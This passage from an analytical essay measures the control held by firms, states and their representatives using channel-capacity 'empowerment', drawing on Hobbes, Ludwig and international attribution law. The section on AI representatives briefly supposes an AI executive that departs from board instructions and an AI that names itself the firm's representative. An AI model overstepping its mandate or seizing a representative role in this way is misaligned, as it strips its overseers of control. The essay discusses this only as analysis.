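and the second is log₂ 5. Both are far above the 0.92 bits of the board's two decisions. But the members do not always come out ahead. Suppose the board could choose any of five targets, from no plants on high output to all four, with a standing rule about which plants go first, and every manager obeyed. The decision would then carry log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, which is more than the managers could transmit by choosing separately. A good procedure can beat a crowd of free individuals, even though each of its orders is something those individuals could have done.

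The comparison depends on what the sensor records. If it recorded which plants were on high output, each manager would control a separate part of the reading. Independent managers would then reach the full 4 bits, so coordination would add nothing. The board's five targets would still give only 2.32 bits.

Independent capacity is also much harder to compute. Finding the coordinated figure is a convex problem, so a program that keeps moving towards higher values will end at the highest one. This is no longer true when the members must act independently. Seshadri and colleagues cite a proof that computing independent capacity precisely is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all channels. They provide a workable method for two senders, but a ministry has many more. An analyst who reports a coordinated figure for a large organisation may have chosen it only because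 the independent figure was too hard to compute.

### How much coordination is worth

Capdepuy and colleagues studied the gap between the two capacities in a minimal model. Two agents each act once, at the same time, from a fixed starting state, and both then see the whole resulting state. A single variable C represents everything they have in common beforehand, such as shared experience or an agreed plan. Any correlation between their actions has to come from C.

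To find out how much coordination can increase capacity, they sampled channels with two senders, two actions each and four possible outcomes. They allowed only probabilities that are multiples of a quarter, which gives 35 possible distributions for each pair of actions and 35⁴ = 1,500,625 possible channels. Coordination at most doubled the capacity, both in this search and in further searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes.

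The cart hauled by two people reaches that limit exactly, with half a bit when the haulers act separately and one bit when they coordinate. Capdepuy and colleagues include the same channel among their examples, calling it the binary totalistic channel.

Seshadri and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, so the doubling is not a general law. In their channels, each sender submits a question and an answer. The questions get through perfectly if the answers win a certain game, and otherwise a random set of questions comes out. Senders who can confer will always win, provided that every set of questions has a winning set of answers, whereas separate senders may nearly always lose. In a simpler example, two operators each enter one of 1,024 codes, and a machine carries out the corresponding instruction if the codes match and a random one if they differ. Operators who coordinate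 have 10 bits of control, but operators who choose separately have less than 1.6, because the more codes they use, the less often they agree. For a group whose work consists mainly of matching one another's actions, almost all the measured control may depend on coordination.

The most puzzling result of the search was that coordination can raise capacity by more than the amount of coordination used, measured as the mutual information I(A; B) between the two agents' actions. One would expect the gain to be no larger than I(A; B), and in most of the sampled channels it was not. An exception was the binary erasure channel, where each of two agents sends 0 or 1 and the outcome shows only whether both sent 0, both sent 1 or they differed. This is the four-plant firm with only two plants. Independent agents reach 1.5 bits and coordinated ones log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, a gain of 0.085 bits for only 0.082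 bits of coordination. Capdepuy and colleagues could not explain the surplus, but conjectured that the shared information might somehow count twice.

The arithmetic of small correlations helps explain the surplus. If the two agents agree 55% of the time instead of 50%, the coordination takes only 0.007 bits, but the outcome carries 0.043 bits more, about six times as much. For slight correlations, the coordination required grows with the square of the correlation, while the benefit grows in direct proportion to it, so the benefit per bit of coordination is greatest when the correlation is smallest.

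Engineers have proved much stronger results of this kind. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, analyse channels with a "cooperation facilitator", a node that receives a limited amount of information from every sender and sends a limited amount back. For a large class of channels, including the binary erasure channel, the ratio of the gain from cooperation to the rate shared with the senders grows without limit as that rate shrinks to zero. Their earlier paper, *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)* (2015), shows a large gain for all two-sender channels outside a special class. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) gives a sequence of channels whose gain grows almost exponentially with the shared rate.

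The firm with four plants belongs to the class covered by the 2016 theorem, so a very small amount of guidance could produce a gain many times its size there too. The gain per bit of coordination falls as the managers approach the maximum. Making all five counts equally likely takes 0.36 bits of coordination (the amount by which the managers' separate entropies exceed their joint entropy) and gains only 0.29 bits.

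### When members get in each other's way

Coordination is useful only if the members interfere with each other in a particular way, and Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels into three classes by how members interfere. In a non-interfering channel, each member affects a separate part of the outcome. The two capacities are then equal, and correlating the members' actions can only reduce the variety of outcomes they produce. The firm is a channel of this kind when the sensor records each plant separately.

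A weakly interfering channel also has equal capacities, but the members benefit from knowing about each other. The example is a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, either of which changes the lamp. Two people always have 1 bit of control between them. If both flip their switches at random, neither has any control alone, because the other's flips make the result random. A common signal that tells them whose turn it is would let each control the lamp half the time, with the total still 1 bit.

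In a strongly interfering channel, coordination raises the total itself, as it does for the cart and for the number of plants on high output.

A simulated world shows how easily a group passes from one class to another. Two agents stand on a line of tiles and move at the same moment. They cannot occupy the same tile. If both try to enter the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random. Capdepuy and colleagues calculated both capacities for three starting distances, first with agents that must move left or right and then with agents that may also stay where they are:

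| Starting position | Must move: independent | Must move: coordinated | May stay: independent | May stay: coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Agents two tiles apart cannot collide in a single step, so coordination gains them nothing. When they are touching and may stay put, they have nine pairs of actions but only six possible results, since four of the pairs leave both agents where they were. Coordinated agents can make the six results equally likely, which gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Independent agents can't avoid the redundant pairs without also giving up useful ones. If touching agents have to move, however, coordination gains them nothing, because their four pairs of actions lead to four different results. Adding the option to stay put changes the class of the channel, so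 to tell whether coordination matters, an analyst needs to know exactly which actions each member can take as well as how the members are related.

Coordination adds less than 0.1 bits in the grid world, and Capdepuy and colleagues warn that their simplifications may not carry over to longer periods, imperfect sensors or larger groups. The firm's gain of 0.29 bits is larger but still modest. With the two operators and their codes, however, coordination accounts for more than four fifths of the capacity, so it is worth asking where it comes from.

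### Whose control the gain is

Capdepuy and colleagues also proved that when an onlooker knows the common signal C, the most information the agents can send equals the independent capacity. With C known, the agents' remaining choices are independent of each other, so they can do no better than agents who never had a signal. This doesn't contradict the benefit of coordination, which arises when the onlooker doesn't know C.

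The two findings fit together because the information in the outcome has two parts:

I(A, B; S) = I(C; S) + I(A, B; S | C).

The first part is the information the outcome provides about the common signal, and the second is what the members add on their own. The second part cannot exceed the independent capacity, so any gain above that capacity must come from the first.

In the two-plant version of the firm, for instance, a signal could order both plants high one time in six, order both low one time in six, and otherwise leave the managers to toss coins. This gives the maximum total of 1.585 bits, but the managers' own contribution falls from 1.5 bits to 1 because they choose freely only two thirds of the time. The signal supplies the other 0.585 bits. With four plants and five fully obeyed targets, the managers contribute nothing and the signal supplies all 2.32 bits.

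Capdepuy and colleagues do not discuss firms or states, but the split suggests that the gain in control belongs to whatever supplies the common signal. In a firm or state, that is mostly the decision procedure, whose resolutions and statutes give many people instructions at once. If this inference is right, someone who credits the group with its members' coordinated capacity has already included the procedure's contribution, but attributed it to the members.

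A defender of members' behaviour can object that the procedure gets its instructions from members too. The cooperation facilitator of Noorzad and colleagues partly supports this objection. Their gains are real increases in what the senders transmit of their own messages, with no signal to discount, but the theorem requires the facilitator to receive input from every sender before it responds. A cooperative whose managers vote on the output target is similar, and we can trace its gain through the vote to the managers. In the four-plant firm, the signal comes from the directors. They are also members, but they run no plant, so their influence appears in the joint action only as a correlation between other people's choices, and a list of those choices doesn't show that the directors caused the correlation.

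### A score for each member

Another response is to give up the joint action and measure each member separately. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv did so in three grid-world experiments in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). In the first, two agents of various shapes moved about an 8 × 8 grid and sensed their own position and up to six bits of the other's. An agent's empowerment rose only when the two could obstruct each other and also sense something of each other's position. The second experiment varied the number of agents. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, where agents had enough neighbours to interact with and enough room to move. In the third, each of 1,000 agents moved towards whatever situation gave it the most empowerment. The agents formed dense clusters, sometimes enclosed by a ring of other agents. These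 clusters lasted for a while and then dissolved.

Shah and colleagues (2026) turn this approach into a general method for continuous movement. They treat other agents' actions as noise, an idea taken from the interference channel, a model in which every sender has its own receiver. Here each agent's receiver is its own future state. The method first approximates the effect of small pushes as linear and limits each agent's total effort. Each agent in turn then spreads its effort over the movements that most affect its own future, given what the others are currently doing. The rounds continue until no agent can improve by changing alone. Engineers call this procedure iterative water-filling.

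Shah and colleagues first tested two pendulum agents joined by a tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and sense only its own angle. When the two were about equally strong, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent with a weak partner. When the right-hand agent acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could stand upright even with a motor too weak to lift it unaided.

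In the flock, each agent controlled its own turning and sensed its own heading. Under ordinary flocking rules, which turn each agent towards its neighbours' direction, average empowerment fell steadily as the flock aligned. Agents that sought their own empowerment kept it much higher by splitting into the two opposing bands. In a further run with 100 agents, all but one served a single leader. The leader flew against the others, which aligned with each other, and its empowerment rose.

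None of these figures can be a score for the pair or the flock, because the agents have no common receiver at which their joint effect could be measured. The average can fall while the flock as a whole becomes easier to steer. Shah and colleagues were asking what agents do when each pursues its own control, and separate receivers are the natural choice for that question.

Adding up the members' scores does not give a group score either. Suppose each of the four managers cares about the total count. If the other three set their plants at random, a manager's own setting carries 0.22 bits about the count, and the four scores add up to 0.88. If the other three leave their plants alone, each manager scores 1 bit and the scores add up to 4. The managers' coordinated capacity is 2.32 bits in both cases. The first sum is too low because each score treats the other managers' settings as noise. The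 second is too high because it counts the same changes in the total several times.

### Coordination that nobody can arrange

The coordinated figure has its own serious weakness. It is 2.32 bits whether the managers are a practised team or have never met. If compliance with the board fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the board's decision would no longer affect the plants, but the managers' joint behaviour would still score 2.32 bits, as it would if the entire board resigned.

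Whether a group's members can act together is a large part of what we want to know, so it isn't enough to reply that capacity measures potential and was never meant to predict what anyone will do. That reply is fair for a single person, because the same nervous system controls both hands and we rarely need to ask whether they can cooperate.

Using independent capacity instead avoids the assumption, but it measures a strange kind of control. Four managers who each toss a coin achieve the full 2.03 bits, although none of them chooses the count and they hit any given target only by luck. Exactly two plants run at high output in 3/8 of the quarters, and all four do in 1/16. Capdepuy and colleagues similarly note that agents in the totalistic channel must coordinate to produce a particular varied sequence of outcomes with certainty. A high independent capacity means that one can infer much from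 the outcome about what the members did, even if they could never agree on an outcome and bring it about.

It is better to count only the joint actions that the members could actually arrange. Tsiokos defines a similar "feasible empowerment", which includes only the action sequences that an agent's starting budget covers. For a group, the limited resource would be communication. Noorzad and colleagues analyse senders who can confer over lines of limited capacity before they transmit. Two senders get the full benefit from one round of conversation, but with three or more a second round can help, because one sender may need to hear from several others before saying anything useful. An analyst who knew how much the four managers could tell each other before each quarter could, in principle, calculate a figure between 2.03 and 2.32 bits.

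This is the best defence of the definition, though the definition loses some of its appeal as a result. To say which joint actions are feasible, the analyst has to describe who talks to whom, who listens and which messages people act on. For a firm, this means describing its decision procedure, including the informal parts missing from the statutes. If the managers can coordinate only by following the board, the feasible joint actions are the ones the board can order, and the definition becomes close to the one based on ratified decisions.

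### Private lives and second memberships

If a firm's action is everything its employees do, it also includes things unrelated to the firm, such as lunch, gossip and the choice of a school for their children. The usual reply is that the sensor filters these out, because actions with the same effect on its reading count as one. For example, a manager's choice of lunch doesn't change a plant's output, so it doesn't raise the firm's empowerment score.

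The reply works for the count of plants, but not for every sensor. Suppose the sensor were a survey of the town that recorded both the count and whether each manager's house was heated. It would have 5 × 16 = 80 possible readings, and the managers' coordinated capacity would rise from 2.32 to 6.32 bits. On this measure, the firm would gain 4 bits of empowerment from its managers' control over their own home heating. The same problem arises in real cases. Employees of a large company may affect house prices by where they choose to live, or the company's share price by trading on their own account.

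The analyst can exclude the radiators by counting only what people do in their role as members. But the analyst then needs a rule for identifying those acts, and the channel does not contain one. For example, the rule would have to cover whether a manager who bribes an official is acting in his role. If he is, the firm's score includes the bribe. Otherwise the bribe is private, like the soup, and the definition loses one of its advantages over ratified decisions.

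People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose the four managers form a union with no other members. The union's joint action then includes the same four output settings as the firm's, so it too has 2.32 bits of control over the count. The managers' state also scores 2.32 bits, because its members include the managers and the count can carry no more than that. The three scores add up to almost 7 bits, which is three times what the count can carry.

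A defender can rightly say that nobody should add up the groups' empowerment, because the sum is meaningless. Capacities are not shares of a fixed stock. If two people can each switch the same lamp while the other stands still, each has a full bit of empowerment, without contradiction. On this view, the firm, the union and the state really could each control the plants if its members acted together on its behalf.

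The equal scores are harder to justify. If the union wants low output and the board wants high output, we want to know which of them controls the plants, but the definition gives both the same score whatever the managers do. Assigning people's acts to groups by time or place helps in some cases. For example, what people do in working hours could count as the employer's action, and what they do at the evening meeting as the union's. This fails for a strike, where leaving a plant on low output is a single act done in working hours but on the union's behalf.

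Distinguishing the two groups requires an input that differs between them, such as a board resolution and a union instruction. Suppose that the managers always follow the union when it calls for high or low output, and otherwise comply with the board nine times in ten. A union instruction carries 1 bit about the count. The board's resolution carries 0.92 bits if the union has given no instruction and 0 bits if it has. Taking the members' behaviour as the action instead gives both groups 2.32 bits in both cases.

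## Taking a representative's outputs as the action

The action variable can also be the outputs of a representative, such as the orders, signatures and statements of whoever acts for the group. This can distinguish the actions of a firm and a union with the same four managers as members, because the two groups usually have different representatives. The firm's chief executive and the union's general secretary can send those managers different instructions.

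### One voice for many

Most outsiders deal with a group only through its representatives. A supplier deals with whoever signs the contract, and a foreign government deals with an ambassador. Garcia-Godinez (2026) claims in *Proxy Responsibility* that states and corporations can act only through proxies, meaning agents they have authorised to act on their behalf. If that is right, a definition based on representatives covers everything a firm does, provided the analyst finds every representative.

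A representative's outputs are also easy to observe. Orders and signatures come from one office and usually carry a date, so the analyst doesn't have to work out what a divided board meant or record what hundreds of employees did.

The best argument for this definition is that it fits the capacity formula's assumption that something can choose the input freely. That assumption is doubtful for a board that may never form a majority and for managers who have no way to coordinate their behaviour. It is much more realistic for one person, such as a chief executive who can send any of the available orders without first winning a vote.

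Thomas Hobbes based a theory of the state on the unity a group gains by having a single representative. In *Leviathan* (1651), the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* distinguishes an actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, from an author, who owns what the actor does. An agreement the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if the author had made it. A crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for it with every member's consent, and the unity belongs to the representative, since the members remain many.

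The representative may also be an assembly, and then the majority speaks for all. But Hobbes denies that an assembly is a representative if every member has a veto, because it will often be unable to speak. On his view, three directors who need unanimity would not represent their firm, even though their decision has the same capacity of 1 bit as it would under majority rule.

In *Proxy Agency* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains representation without supposing that the group becomes an agent. On his account, a spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement because the members have given them that status and the audience accepts the arrangement, just as a piece of wood is the king in chess because both players treat it as the king. The members remain the only agents, and each contributes to the announcement by helping to authorise it. People who join later contribute by accepting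 the organisation's structure.

Ludwig's condition about the audience affects the channel's capacity. If a government falls and its ministers keep signing decrees in exile, the decrees may have no effect because officials no longer recognise the office. The channel from the ministers' outputs then has little or no capacity, even if the constitution still gives them authority.

### When the representative goes too far

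Hobbes and Ludwig differ on what happens when a representative exceeds the authority given. For Hobbes, members own everything their representative does if they give authority "without stint", and otherwise only what falls within the limits they set. A later chapter, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, applies this to companies, provinces and other bodies under a sovereign. If a single representative does something that neither the body's letters of authority nor the law permits, it is that person's own act. Someone who borrows money in a company's name without authority, for example, owes the debt personally. If an assembly exceeds its authority, its decree is the act of the assembly and of those who voted for it, but not of those who voted against it. Only the sovereign of a state has no such limits.

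Ludwig argues in *Proxy Assertion* that a principal, here the group, may afterwards disavow or endorse whatever a spokesperson says beyond the authority given. If the principal knows what the spokesperson has said and has had a chance to disavow it, silence often counts as endorsement.

Hobbes's version is easier to model as a channel because the analyst can list the group's possible actions before anyone acts. On Ludwig's version, whether an order was the firm's may depend on whether the firm later endorses or disavows it, and the firm may wait to see how the order turns out. A firm that disavowed every order its managers failed to carry out would appear to have perfectly obedient managers. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the list in advance and treat later endorsements and disavowals as further actions of the group.

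### Office, outputs and mandate

The analyst should first tie the variable to an office rather than a person, so that it keeps its meaning when the chief executive changes. A group may have many such offices. The board authorises the chief executive, who authorises lawyers to file papers and recruiters to hire staff. Ludwig observes that nearly every complex organisation has such chains of authorisation. If the analyst measures only the chief executive's outputs, the recruiters become part of the environment. If the analyst includes everyone with some authority, the input is again a list of many people's acts, with the same coordination problems as members' behaviour.

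Outsiders can also choose a group's representative. Salkin, who writes about informal political representation, argues that an audience can give this role to someone who was never authorised by the group and never intended to speak for it. One of Salkin's examples is the American educator Booker T. Washington. What such a person says may greatly affect what happens to the group, although its members have no control over what is said.

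A representative's official outputs need to be separated from private ones. A spokesperson who jokes with reporters is speaking personally, and Ludwig shows how people exploit the unclear boundary between the two roles. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokesperson for President Trump, cast doubt on Barack Obama's denial that he had ordered a phone tap, but said she could not speak for the president on whether he believed the accusation. Formal marks, such as a signature with a job title, make official outputs easier to identify, but relying on them would leave out orders that an executive gives by telephone.

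Even an official statement may be only partly the group's action. When a spokesperson chooses the wording, Ludwig attributes the gist to the group and the details to the spokesperson. This suggests that statements with the same gist should count as one available action. A clumsy phrase can move a share price, so if the sensor variable includes the share price, listing every phrasing separately would raise the firm's empowerment score through choices the firm never made.

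Finally, the analyst has to state the limits of the mandate. Hobbes looks for them in the body's written letters of authority and, where the letters don't specify a limit, in the general law. Some limits apply to a whole series of acts, such as a cap on how much a chief executive may borrow in a year. The analyst can model these on Tsiokos's feasible empowerment, which admits only action sequences that a starting budget covers. Any series of loans that would exceed the cap is then excluded, even if each loan would be permissible by itself.

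### Three orders and 1.09 bits

Suppose that the chief executive of the four-plant firm can order all four plants, two named plants or none to run at high output, and that the plants not named must run at low output. Each manager complies with probability 0.9, as before. The channel is then:

| Plants on high output | After "all four" | After "two" | After "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6561 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
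| 3 | 0.2916 | 0.1476 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.6886 | 0.0486 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.1476 | 0.2916 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0081 | 0.6561 |

The outer columns are the board's two decisions. The middle column allows for errors that cancel out, because two plants run at high output whether all four managers comply or one manager in each pair does the opposite.

With three orders, it is no longer obvious how often to use each one. The standard way to find these frequencies is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts them repeatedly. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejects the algorithm as too slow for robots in real time, but it takes almost no time on a table this small.

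If the chief executive uses the three orders equally often, "all four" and "none" each convey 1.18 bits, and "two" conveys only 0.88 because its results are easier to mistake for those of another order. The average is 1.08 bits. Using the middle order less often makes it more informative when it comes. At a frequency of 25.6%, with the other two orders at 37.2% each, all three convey the same amount and no further adjustment helps. The entropy of the count is then 2.285 bits, of which 1.195 remain once the order is known, so the capacity is

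2.285 − 1.195 = 1.09 bits.

The extra order adds only 0.17 bits to the board's 0.92. With perfect compliance it would have added 0.58, raising the capacity from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. The managers' errors reduce capacity more with three orders than with two because neighbouring orders can produce the same result. For example, three plants run at high output in 29% of quarters after "all four" and in 15% after "two". Adding orders for exactly one and exactly three plants would raise the capacity only to 1.11 bits, so this firm would gain far more from reliable managers than from more detailed orders.

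### Representatives who are not in control, or not under control

The easiest case is a figurehead, a chief executive who merely passes on the board's two decisions without error. The orders have a capacity of 0.92 bits, the same as the decisions. This score is correct for the firm, but it does not measure the chief executive's personal power. If the analyst lists all three orders because the office is entitled to send them, the score rises to 1.09 bits. That is too high, because the board never chooses the middle option and the figurehead never departs from the board's decisions.

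An executive may also act beyond the mandate. Suppose the board has authorised only "all four" and "none", but the chief executive sometimes orders two plants to run at high output because it seems prudent. The managers obey this order as reliably as any other. If the analyst includes it, the firm scores 1.09 bits, of which 0.17 come from the unauthorised option. Counting only authorised orders lowers the score to 0.92 bits.

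However, limiting the menu does not help when the chief executive sends an order that is permissible but wrong. If the chief executive reverses the board's decision one time in ten, the orders still have a capacity of 0.92 bits, but the board's decision has a capacity of only 0.50. If the chief executive ignores the board, the orders' capacity is still 0.92 and the decision's is zero. As long as the decision affects the plants only through the orders, the orders' information divides into two parts, as it did for members who follow a common signal. One part comes from the board's decision, and the other comes from choices the representative makes that the decision did not settle. Some of the second part may be useful discretion, which firms hire executives to exercise, but the calculation does not separate it from disobedience.

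It also isn't always possible to tell from the order itself whether the representative stayed within the mandate. Garcia-Godinez imagines a chief executive who has authority to negotiate a contract with a supplier and takes kickbacks to secure the deal. The company may argue that this exceeded the chief executive's authority, although the signed contract could look the same as an honest one. The law has its own rules for when such an act binds the company.

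In the third case, an outsider controls the representative. A rival firm might blackmail the chief executive and dictate every order. The orders still have a capacity of 1.09 bits, because the analyst calculates it by intervening to set the orders, regardless of what normally determines them. If the chief executive passes on the rival's instructions without error, those instructions also have a capacity of 1.09 bits, while the board's decision has zero. An analyst who looks only at the chief executive's orders will not detect the rival's control.

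Requiring authorisation excludes some puppets. Ludwig argues that a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's assets acts in the child's name but is not the child's proxy, because the child never authorised the guardian. We don't say that the child buys and sells the assets. By the same reasoning, if an invading army installed a governor, the governor's acts would not be the occupied state's. But the requirement doesn't exclude the blackmailed chief executive, whom the board authorised and who still holds the office. Ludwig also allows a group to give an outsider the power to appoint its proxies, so a record of valid appointments does not show who controls the orders.

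### Counting only what members could reverse

One repair is to count an output as the group's only if the members could reverse it. This would exclude the outputs of a puppet whom the members can neither overrule nor dismiss. It also fits Ludwig's view that a group often endorses what it knowingly lets stand. The figurehead's orders would still count as the group's if the members could overrule the board.

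This repair has a serious drawback, because some of the most important things that groups do are irreversible. A firm cannot undo the demolition of a plant, and a government cannot undo a missile strike. If only reversible outputs counted, the government's ability to launch missiles would add nothing to its measured empowerment. The analyst could instead ask whether the members could have stopped the act beforehand, but this assumes that they would have known about it in time.

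It is also unclear when the members count as able to reverse something. A company's shareholders may be able to dismiss the chief executive if enough of them vote together, even though no single shareholder can. If the analyst assumes that they can always coordinate, the repair has the same main weakness as coordinated capacity. If the analyst specifies who may call a vote and how many votes are needed, the definition again depends on the group's procedure.

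Even when the members have a working veto, the repaired definition overstates their control. Suppose the rival makes the chief executive order all four plants to run at high output, and the shareholders can cancel this order, which replaces it with the two-plant order. Their choice between the two carries about 0.62 bits of information about the count, and they cannot order all the plants to low output. But if every order is reversible in this way, the firm's empowerment under the repaired definition is still 1.09 bits. Reversibility can therefore help rule out representatives, but measuring the members' own control requires a separate calculation with their veto as the input.

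### AI systems as representatives

A representative can be an AI system. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, discusses a proposal to give everyone a personal AI system that acts faithfully for them. The proposal responds to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI systems replace them. Kulveit asks whether firms and states would get such representatives too. If not, the proposal needs an explanation of how individuals could obtain AI systems while powerful organisations went without. If so, the organisations' systems would probably be stronger than those of individuals, because organisations could spend more on computation.

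Large firms already hire better lawyers than most individuals can afford, but Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap. A firm relies on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. That thinking is also spread over many people, who lose information and struggle to coordinate. AI systems could remove these limits, and a firm could design its systems to share information and plans. Personal systems serve people with different goals and may be harder to coordinate. Kulveit concludes that personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need institutions, such as a state committed to empowering its citizens.

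These are predictions, and Kulveit calls some of them bets. Kulveit's research group tried to test how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, but cut the work back for lack of funding. In the four-plant firm, better internal coordination would raise the capacity of the chief executive's three orders from 1.09 to 1.58 bits if AI systems replaced the managers and carried out every order.

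Whether the firm's members would share in that gain depends on who chooses the orders. Suppose an AI system also replaces the chief executive and can set any number of the four plants to high output without error. Its outputs have a capacity of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The board tells it to expand or contract, and it follows the instruction at all four plants nine times in ten and does the opposite at all four otherwise, so the board's instruction carries 0.53 bits. If the analyst takes the system's outputs as the firm's action, the firm appears to have gained a great deal of control by replacing its staff, even though the board's own figure fell from the 0.92 bits it had with unreliable human managers. Another danger is that an AI system told to increase the firm's empowerment could name itself as the representative.

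Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent that can act intentionally, not a mere instrument. A simple program that forwards the board's orders would then be part of the firm's machinery, and the action would belong to whoever instructs it. More capable systems may meet the requirement, but that would not make their choices the board's. Measuring the channel from the system's outputs shows what the system could do with the firm's plants, whereas measuring the channel from the board's instructions shows what the board could do by using the system.

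Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the second choice when they measure a person's empowerment alongside a robot. The person's actions are the input, and the robot's behaviour is part of the channel. For a firm, the inputs would be the instructions the board could give. If the board sets only general goals, such as raising profit or raising market share, the system might respond to both by running all four plants at high output. These goals would count as a single action, and a board that could choose only between them would have 0 bits of control over the number of plants on high output.

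## Borrowing the law's rules for whose acts are the group's

Courts must decide whether a firm acts through its board or through the people and machines that carry out the board's instructions, because they have to determine who pays for damage. Judges and legislators have therefore developed attribution rules, which settle whose conduct counts as that of a company or a state. Such a rule could directly define the action variable, with conduct attributed to the group as the input and everyone else's conduct as part of the environment.

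An analyst who borrows a legal rule doesn't have to invent one, and courts have already tested the existing rules on hard cases. But the rules differ by area of law, so a group's act may be what its board resolved, what its staff did or what its representative signed.

### Everything that officials do

The main attribution rules for states are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of lawyers that drafts rules of international law for the United Nations, and most international lawyers accept its rules on attribution as existing law. It rejected the broadest way of counting members' behaviour as the state's, which would make a state answer for everything its nationals, residents and companies do. One reason was respect for the autonomy of people who act on their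 own account.

Under Article 4, a state's acts are instead those of its organs. These include parliament, the courts, provincial governments and individual police officers, and junior officials count as much as senior ones. In an 1871 case that the Commission cites, the umpire described a government as "the aggregate of all officers and men in authority". Article 5 adds the acts of bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise public authority. For instance, if a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not.

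The channel's input is the joint behaviour of all these people in their official capacity. The definition based on members' behaviour lacked this restriction. The managers of the four-plant firm do not heat their homes in an official capacity, so their radiators no longer count towards the firm's score, which returns from 6.32 to 2.32 bits.

Official capacity can be hard to establish, though. In the 1920s a claims commission considered two attacks on a Mexican consul by the same Texas deputy constable. It treated the first as a private act but held the United States responsible for the second, in which the constable showed his badge and took the consul to jail. A court can decide such cases one at a time, after hearing evidence, but an analyst has to classify every act the officials might perform, including those nobody has yet tried.

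Under Article 7, what officials do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission's main example is the murder of a French national named Caire by two Mexican officers, who had tried to extort money from him, then took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. It would have been responsible even if their superiors had issued countermanding orders. If only the government's decision is treated as the group's action, this kind of disobedience is noise in the channel, but under Article 7 it is part of the action.

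International law has a rule for who can make promises on a state's behalf, which the Commission says has nothing to do with attribution for responsibility. A head of state or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty without showing special authority. A police officer cannot, although the state is responsible for the conduct of all three. An analyst who wants to know what treaties a state could make would therefore use the outputs of the representatives who can commit it, even if officials' behaviour is the right input for another question.

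### Effective and overall control

States can also act through people who hold no office. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is an act of the state if that person is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It is hard to say how much control is enough.

The International Court of Justice faced this question in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The contras were rebels who fought Nicaragua's government with American money, weapons and training. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for the contras' abuses. The Court disagreed, even assuming that American support had been decisive and had included help choosing targets. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming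 the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), holding that "overall control" is enough for an organised armed group. The state must help plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as pay for it, but need not direct each operation. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, which had been the issue in *Tadić*.

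To see how the choice matters, suppose a government decides each month whether to fund a militia. If it does, the militia attacks one of eight villages, which its commanders choose without consulting the government. Otherwise, the militia stays in camp. The sensor variable records which village was attacked, if any.

If overall control is enough, and the government has it, the militia's acts count as the government's. The government's input then has nine values, and the capacity is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Under the stricter test, the attacks remain the militia's, and the government's input is its decision on funding. That decision carries exactly 1 bit, because it determines whether an attack takes place but not where, and the commanders account for the 2.17-bit difference.

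The stricter test therefore gives the better measure here, but it is still a threshold. A court has to say yes or no, while capacity could take any value in between. If the government could steer the militia to one half of the villages or the other, its decisions would carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough control to make the attacks the government's.

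### Directing minds, employees and senior managers

The traditional rule for companies in English criminal law is much narrower than the rule for states. Under the identification doctrine, a company commits a crime that requires a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" commits it. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The company had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with another person, and the judges held that the manager was another person, which in channel terms makes him part of the environment.

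The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, shows how few people qualify as a directing mind. In a 2018 case against Barclays, the High Court required a directing mind to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant function, which even a director does not automatically have. A firm where committees decide everything important may have no such person, and an analyst who adopted this rule would then have to use the board's resolutions instead. For the four-plant firm, that again gives 0.92 bits.

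Vicarious liability is far broader. An employer generally has to compensate people for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show how far this liability extends. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the company liable for a petrol station attendant who assaulted a customer, although his supervisor had told him to stop. In 2020 the same court held that the company was not liable for an auditor with a grudge against it who published the payroll data of thousands of colleagues.

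If the input is everything that employees do in the course of their employment, the firm's capacity is 2.32 bits, as it was for members' behaviour. But vicarious liability is a weak basis for calling that behaviour the firm's action, because it is usually understood to make the employer liable for a wrong that somebody else committed.

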